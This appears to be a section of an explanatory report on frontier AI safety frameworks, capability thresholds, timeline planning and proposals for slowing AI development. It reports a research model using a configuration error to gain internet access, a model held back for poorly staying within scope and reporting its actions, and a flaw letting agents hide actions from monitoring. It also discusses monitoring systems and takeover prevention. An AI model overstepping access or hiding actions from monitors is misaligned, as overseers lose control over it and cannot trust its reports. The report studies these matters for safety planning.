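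OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August under new rules. Evidence that Astra might be Critical contributed to the caution, but Astra played no part in the July attack.

The attack exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it, but the test environment lacked those safeguards. At the High level, the framework required protection against misbehaving models for large-scale internal use, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. A model can cause harm while developers are still testing whether it is dangerous, so safeguards that depend on the test's result come too late to prevent that harm.

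OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI accepted this increase even though most of those models had not crossed a new capability threshold.

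In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October after cutting the training systems off from the internet, but did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI made this decision because of the model's behavior, and none of the framework's capability thresholds would have required it.

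OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing is weak evidence that commercial pressure rushed the release, since OpenAI had already delayed a flagship product by almost two months while competing closely with Anthropic. OpenAI's short pauses also cast some doubt on the idea that a leading developer cannot pause alone, though they provide little evidence about whether it could survive the much longer pause that Anthropic's old pledge might have required.

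In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, as Critical and gave it first to selected security teams and other trusted defenders, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. OpenAI now usually limits access in this way when it rates a model's hacking ability as Critical.

### Measuring automated AI research

A developer can test a model's hacking ability by giving it a protected system to attack. Automated AI research is harder to define, and both companies have used measures of what a model can do and of how much it speeds up research.

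Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a threshold based on the work AI could do, which was all the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. The current threshold is based on the pace of AI progress and would be reached if two years of progress happened in one.

OpenAI's Critical threshold uses both a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the company might recognise before its effects appear. The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months.

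OpenAI's lagging indicator cannot give much warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as 15 months brought at the 2024 pace, or about three generations of models, before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. Safeguards for the first of those models would depend on the leading indicator, and the framework does not say how a test would distinguish a superhuman research scientist from a very good one.

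Anthropic's lower threshold has a similar problem. Any measure of speed compares progress over some period with progress before it, and the scores of individual models vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the trend. If the score of each model contains a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the company releases models at times *t*<sub>i</sub> with an average of *t̄*, the standard error of the estimated speed is

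$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index, and the true speed then doubles to 30. The company releases a model every two months, starting on the day of the change, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The table assumes that the company knows the old speed exactly and that its best estimate of the new speed happens to be correct.

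| Time since the change | 95% range for the speed-up | Progress made, at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.9 to 3.1 times | 8 months |
| 6 months | 1.3 to 2.7 times | 12 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 16 months |
| 12 months | 1.7 to 2.3 times | 24 months |

After four months, the company could not rule out that nothing had changed. After a year, its models had advanced as far as they once would have in two years, but it still could not say for certain whether it was just above or just below a threshold of two. METR's October range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, was about as wide as the six-month range.

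Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused, so even an exact figure for the total speed-up would not settle the question. More computing power, more staff and better ideas from people also make research faster. METR could only estimate AI's share, and Anthropic cannot repeat the same year without AI to check that estimate.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement requires a similar comparison with an imaginary assistant in 2024. In practice, the company relies on tests of separate research skills. It declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the first model it had released at that level, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests asked models to do the following:

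- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
- write programs that run calculations faster on an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget of time and computing
- build machine-learning models for past competitions.

These skills are useful, and a company can measure them before they change the speed of its research. But the scores are hard to convert into an estimate of that speed. A big gain on a test could speed up research only a little if other steps stay slow, and a modest gain could speed it up a lot if it removed the last step that needed a person.

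Setting High well below Critical partly makes up for this. OpenAI wrote in the framework that by the time it reached High, it would need to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. That is a sensible use of an early trigger, but the framework's only specific requirement for self-improvement at High is stronger security.

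### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework provides for outside tests only when OpenAI considers them necessary, available and feasible. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore work for the company that would lose money from a delay.

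Despite this conflict of interest, Anthropic acted as a precaution in 2025, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The resulting safeguards still allowed a release within weeks, so these decisions are only limited evidence of how a company would judge whether it had reached a threshold that required it to stop for a year.

OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards, so much depends on how strictly OpenAI applies the condition on overall risk.

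Laws now slightly limit developers' freedom to change their safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though they can still weaken a framework if they publish the new version and explain why. Governments could go further by setting the thresholds themselves, but a fixed measure can become outdated, as the EU's compute threshold has.

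Both companies have also started to rely on safety checks that do not wait for a threshold. Anthropic produces regular risk reports. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing the rules.

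According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. With a review at every stage, the company doesn't have to notice exactly when a model becomes dangerous. But the reviews also delay models that turn out to be harmless, and they depend just as much on how strict the reviewers are.

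Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. In October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported that their trial review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

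## Dividing effort between early and late arrival dates

A developer that uses capability thresholds can put off its most expensive safeguards until a model is close to needing them. Other preparations have to start earlier, because training safety researchers, building up a regulator or negotiating a treaty can take five to ten years. Funders have to decide now how to divide this longer work between projects that would help if AI transforms the world in 2028 and projects that would help if that happens in 2040.

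### Planning with a broad distribution

In a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that planners should have "broad timelines" rather than commit to an early or late date. A broad timeline is a probability distribution that covers many years.

Ord gives two reasons not to settle on a narrow range of dates. First, well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Second, most forecasters are unsure themselves. In each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, the date by which arrival has a 10% chance is at least 50 years before the date by which it has a 90% chance. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

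The argument from disagreement has limits, since someone who has studied the evidence closely may reasonably trust some forecasts more than others. But even a planner who trusted only Kokotajlo would have needed a broad plan, because his 80% interval from earlier in 2026 ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord points out that if Kokotajlo gave only his median, four years away, most people would take it to mean three to five years.

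Ord also describes two errors that officials make once they hear that the date is uncertain. One is to adopt whichever credible date is convenient, like the mayor who ignores the volcano. He extended this example in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He said the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, because earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, but it should also start digging in case it has ten years.

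The other error is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until the transition is under way, when governments will have time only for crude responses. This is a good reason not to delay measures with long lead times, though quicker ones can often wait for a trigger.

### Weighting each period

To divide effort between periods, a planner can multiply the probability *p* that the transition comes in a period by the difference *k* that effort would make if it did. Researchers call *k* leverage. The share of effort for period *i* is then

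$$s_i = \frac{p_i k_i}{\sum_j p_j k_j}$$

Ord converts Kokotajlo's earlier forecast into US presidential terms, giving a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Suppose effort would make three times as much difference in the current term, and twice as much in the next, as in either of the last two periods. Multiplying each percentage by its relative leverage gives 84, 70, 13 and 24, which add up to 191, so the current term gets 84/191, or 44%, of the effort. The table shows how the shares change with other leverage values, all invented for illustration.

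| Leverage in each period | Current term, to January 2029 | Next term, 2029–33 | Following term, 2033–37 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (shares equal the probabilities) | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 44% | 37% | 7% | 13% |
| 10, 3, 1, 1 | 66% | 25% | 3% | 6% |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 19% | 47% | 18% | 16% |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 17% | 22% | 16% | 45% |

The probabilities matter as much as the leverage. Kokotajlo had become much more alarmed by November. If a planner raised the current term's probability to 60%, reduced the others in proportion and kept leverage at 3, 2, 1 and 1, the current term's share would rise from 44% to 75%.

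It may seem odd to divide the effort at all, since the period with the highest product offers the most benefit. If every extra researcher were as useful as the last, all of them should indeed work on that period. But the first few people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the next few. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the effort *x*, the gain from a little more effort in a period is

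$$\frac{p_i k_i}{x_i}$$

A planner who wants the most total benefit moves effort between periods until this gain is equal in all of them, which happens when each *x* is proportional to *p* × *k*.

This result applies to everyone's combined effort. If other people already devote 70% of that effort to the current term and the right share is 44%, a new funder should support work on later dates. Ord likewise wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals specialise in whichever period suits them.

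The formula already accounts for neglect, because the gain is larger where *x* is small. A planner who raises *k* for the current term because few people are preparing for it would count neglect twice. Leverage should reflect other factors, such as how much harm is at stake and how well anyone understands what to do.

### Which dates offer the most leverage

Only people working today can prepare for an early transition, whereas many others will have time to prepare for a late one. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into a model. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared a little extra safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with the same amount aimed at the following 50 years (*L*, for later). The ratio of their values is

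$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because extra work achieves less on a problem that gets a lot of attention. Researchers at the institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

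In a second model, work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to everything people have done on a problem so far, the total stays 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, *h*:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

Median estimates of 0.22 and 3 give a ratio of 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

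His inputs were very uncertain. Five to eight colleagues estimated each one, and the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest estimates and 153 with the highest. The inputs are also out of date. In 2015 "soon" meant before 2035. If arrival before and after 2035 now seems equally likely, and nothing else has changed, work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable as work on late arrival in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. But many more people now prepare for early arrival. If they have already done twice as much work on it as on late arrival, work on late arrival is twice as valuable in the second model.

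Ord had looked at the same question a year earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people are nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone who spends a decade on a particular safety method may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done then could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

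Other work gains from an early start. The sooner people choose a better direction or acquire skills or influence, the longer they benefit. An hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of their work. Some research also has to be done in stages, each finished before the next begins, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for starting late.

Ord therefore recommended spending about a decade mostly on recruitment, training and strategy, then doing more direct research. That decade has passed, and anyone who expects a transition by 2030 can already study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to delay direct research, though it is still a reason to avoid very specific technical work aimed at a transition in 2045.

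*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, which also published Ord's essay, gives a rough idea of how much growth could matter. The effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 1.2 to 1.6 times its present size by 2028 and 2.4 to 7.5 times by 2035. Recruitment would therefore help much more with a transition in 2035 than with one in 2028.

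The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It treats preventing an AI takeover separately from improving the future if no takeover happens, because the best date to focus on is different for each.

| Who is doing what | Dates with the most leverage, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Experts who can start work now on preventing an AI takeover | Towards the early end of 2 to 10 years away |
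| Funders of work to prevent a takeover | Towards the late end of 2 to 10 years away |
| People trying to improve the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups | More than 10 years away |

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. Forethought guesses that this future would be 30% to 50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Experts who can start at once may well manage that, but funders may not, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

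Forethought calls this a rough note and is not very confident in the conclusions, and the percentages are guesses. The case against 2045 depends mostly on assuming that China and other authoritarian countries would have more influence by then, which is plausible but hard to forecast over two decades. The finding that leverage varies with the type of work is more dependable. A security specialist might reasonably use the 3, 2, 1, 1 row of the earlier table, while a foundation with money to spend might use 1, 2, 2, 1.

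Late arrival would also change which plans make sense. Ord points out that by 2035 American export controls would have given China 13 years to build up its own chip industry, a financial crash might have removed today's leading AI companies, and unemployment might have made slowing AI popular with voters. A plan for 2035 that assumes today's governments and companies will still be in place ignores these possibilities. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if the transition were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten.

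Ord thinks that people who expect AI soon give up on slow projects too readily. If a slow project has a chance *q* of being made worthless by AI before it pays off, it still beats a quick alternative when its value would otherwise be more than 1/(1 − *q*) times as high. That means more than 1.25 times for a 20% chance, and more than twice for a 50% chance. Ord says the best slow projects might have 10 or 100 times the impact. A few do, but it is easy to claim such a figure for an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

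Fear of regret can bias people against preparing for either early or late dates. Cotton-Barratt observed that it is hard to ask people to prepare for an unlikely early date when their work will probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord sees others avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made the work obsolete.

### Radical optionality

Governments can partly avoid this choice by building capacities that would be useful whenever the transition comes. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments regulate AI lightly for now and prepare intensively to regulate it later. They start from four assumptions: transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and building the capacity for that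 oversight takes years.

Their main proposals for governments are to:

- require developers to report sensitive information to an agency and publish the rest, with auditors checking it later
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken the law
- give the US government's AI testing centre a basis in law, more money and more to do
- write security standards to prevent the theft of models
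- pay specialists more, hire them faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies
- let an agency, instead of the legislature, define which models the rules cover.

The last proposal addresses thresholds that go out of date. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass another bill.

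Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such measures. They argue that the stakes justify the expense even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That reasoning would support nearly any proposal that might help a little, so a finance ministry could not use it to choose between proposals. Winter and Bullock also call recruitment the most important part of building capacity and say that both the US and the EU are struggling with it. If ten programmes need the same few experts, a government has to decide which programme comes first, however much money it is willing to spend.

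Capacity can disappear before anyone needs it. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which about five companies would have sent the government a short report every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Governments can also lose expertise, as Britain did when it moved its pandemic planners to Brexit work. If a sixth of a team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 40% of the original staff remain after five years.

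A reader of a shorter article by Bullock (2026) thought the Federal Trade Commission would find it very difficult to build an expert staff, because the US Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire its commissioners at will.

These problems affect some measures more than others. A testing team that examines every new model keeps its skills up to date and gives officials useful information even if they never regulate anything. A legal power that nobody uses for ten years has neither advantage. A statute also makes a measure harder for the next government to drop, which is a good reason to give the testing centre a legal basis.

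Waiting to regulate also favours the status quo. Winter and Bullock defend waiting, arguing that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to change once made. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made obsolete. The EU's rewriting of its AI Act also supports their argument.

But a lack of rules can be just as hard to change. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They use this figure to argue against banning state AI laws before a federal law replaces them, since Congress might never pass one. Congress's slow pace is also a problem for their own plan. If officials discover in 2029 that they need a new power, an expert agency can tell Congress what to write but can't make it act. Bullock accepts that people may disagree about when the time to regulate has come, and in that case nothing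 would change.

Legislators could reduce this problem by passing conditional rules now that would take effect when a named trigger occurred. Winter and Bullock mention such rules as one way to stay flexible. The rules deserve a larger place in the plan, because without them the government may still need years to respond to a danger, even with better information about it. They would still need a trigger that officials can measure reliably.

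Powers that governments can use quickly are also easy to abuse. Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend broader emergency powers for this reason. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War took or threatened actions against Anthropic, including forcing it to alter a model, over its position in contract negotiations. Leaving out broader powers lowers the risk of abuse, but a government might need them in a real emergency, so radical optionality offers the least help if a transition arrives suddenly.

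### Slowing development

Planners can also try to change the date. In the July 2026 interview, Ord called for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He prefers this to a pause because people expect a pause to end by itself, as the 2026 pauses at AI companies did within weeks. Under a moratorium, development would resume only if society decided there was a compelling case for it.

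Ord has not settled on what to limit. It could be the level of capability, how much capabilities grow in a year, or the computing that developers use to automate AI research. The first two limits would be hard to enforce because capability is hard to measure.

Ord thinks the extra time would let safety research catch up, since AI may speed up programming more than it speeds up work on keeping AI under control. It would also give society a chance to learn from small failures, as people did when weaker versions of cars and guns caused limited harm. If AI made five years of progress in one year, developers might skip the models whose failures would have prompted new rules. Most of the world has also not yet seriously considered whether it wants superintelligence, and Ord does not think Silicon Valley should decide for everyone. He points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts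 to about 80 million expected deaths.

Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier development and a moratorium on building data centres. They consider both bad policies with no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe. They argue that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their own research, so restrictions in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely. Delay could also lead to deaths if powerful AI would have prevented a war or a pandemic.

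Ord thinks China and the US may agree to a limit once the danger is visible in existing systems. He thinks the alternative, a race to superintelligence, is unstable because a country about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first. Each side would have to check that the other was keeping to the agreement, perhaps through chips that report their location, physical inspections, or matched cuts in computing power. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by sawing bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces.

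A moratorium could also make the eventual transition more dangerous. Ord accepts that chips might pile up during it, and that many developers might gather just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. To limit the build-up of chips, Ord suggests also restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. Because of these risks, Forethought's guess that 2035 would be better than 2027 can't simply be read as the value of an eight-year delay. Part of the advantage of 2035 is that AI would probably improve more gradually if it had proved hard to build. After a delay caused by a ban, AI might still improve very quickly.

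Status quo bias might help a moratorium last. Ord expects that a long moratorium could come to seem normal, discourage investors from betting on its end, and become easier to maintain. The same bias could also keep it in force after researchers had solved the safety problems, so it would need review dates as much as any other plan.

Planners should rely very little on a slowdown until governments agree to one. Suppose a slowdown would halve the 28% chance of a transition before January 2029 by delaying some of those transitions into the next presidential term. A safeguard due to be ready in January 2029 would then have a 14% chance of coming too late. But if the slowdown has only a one in ten chance of happening, the overall chance of being too late falls only from 28% to 26.6%. Developing ways to verify an agreement is still worthwhile, since it would cost far less than the slowdown itself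 and governments are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't verify.
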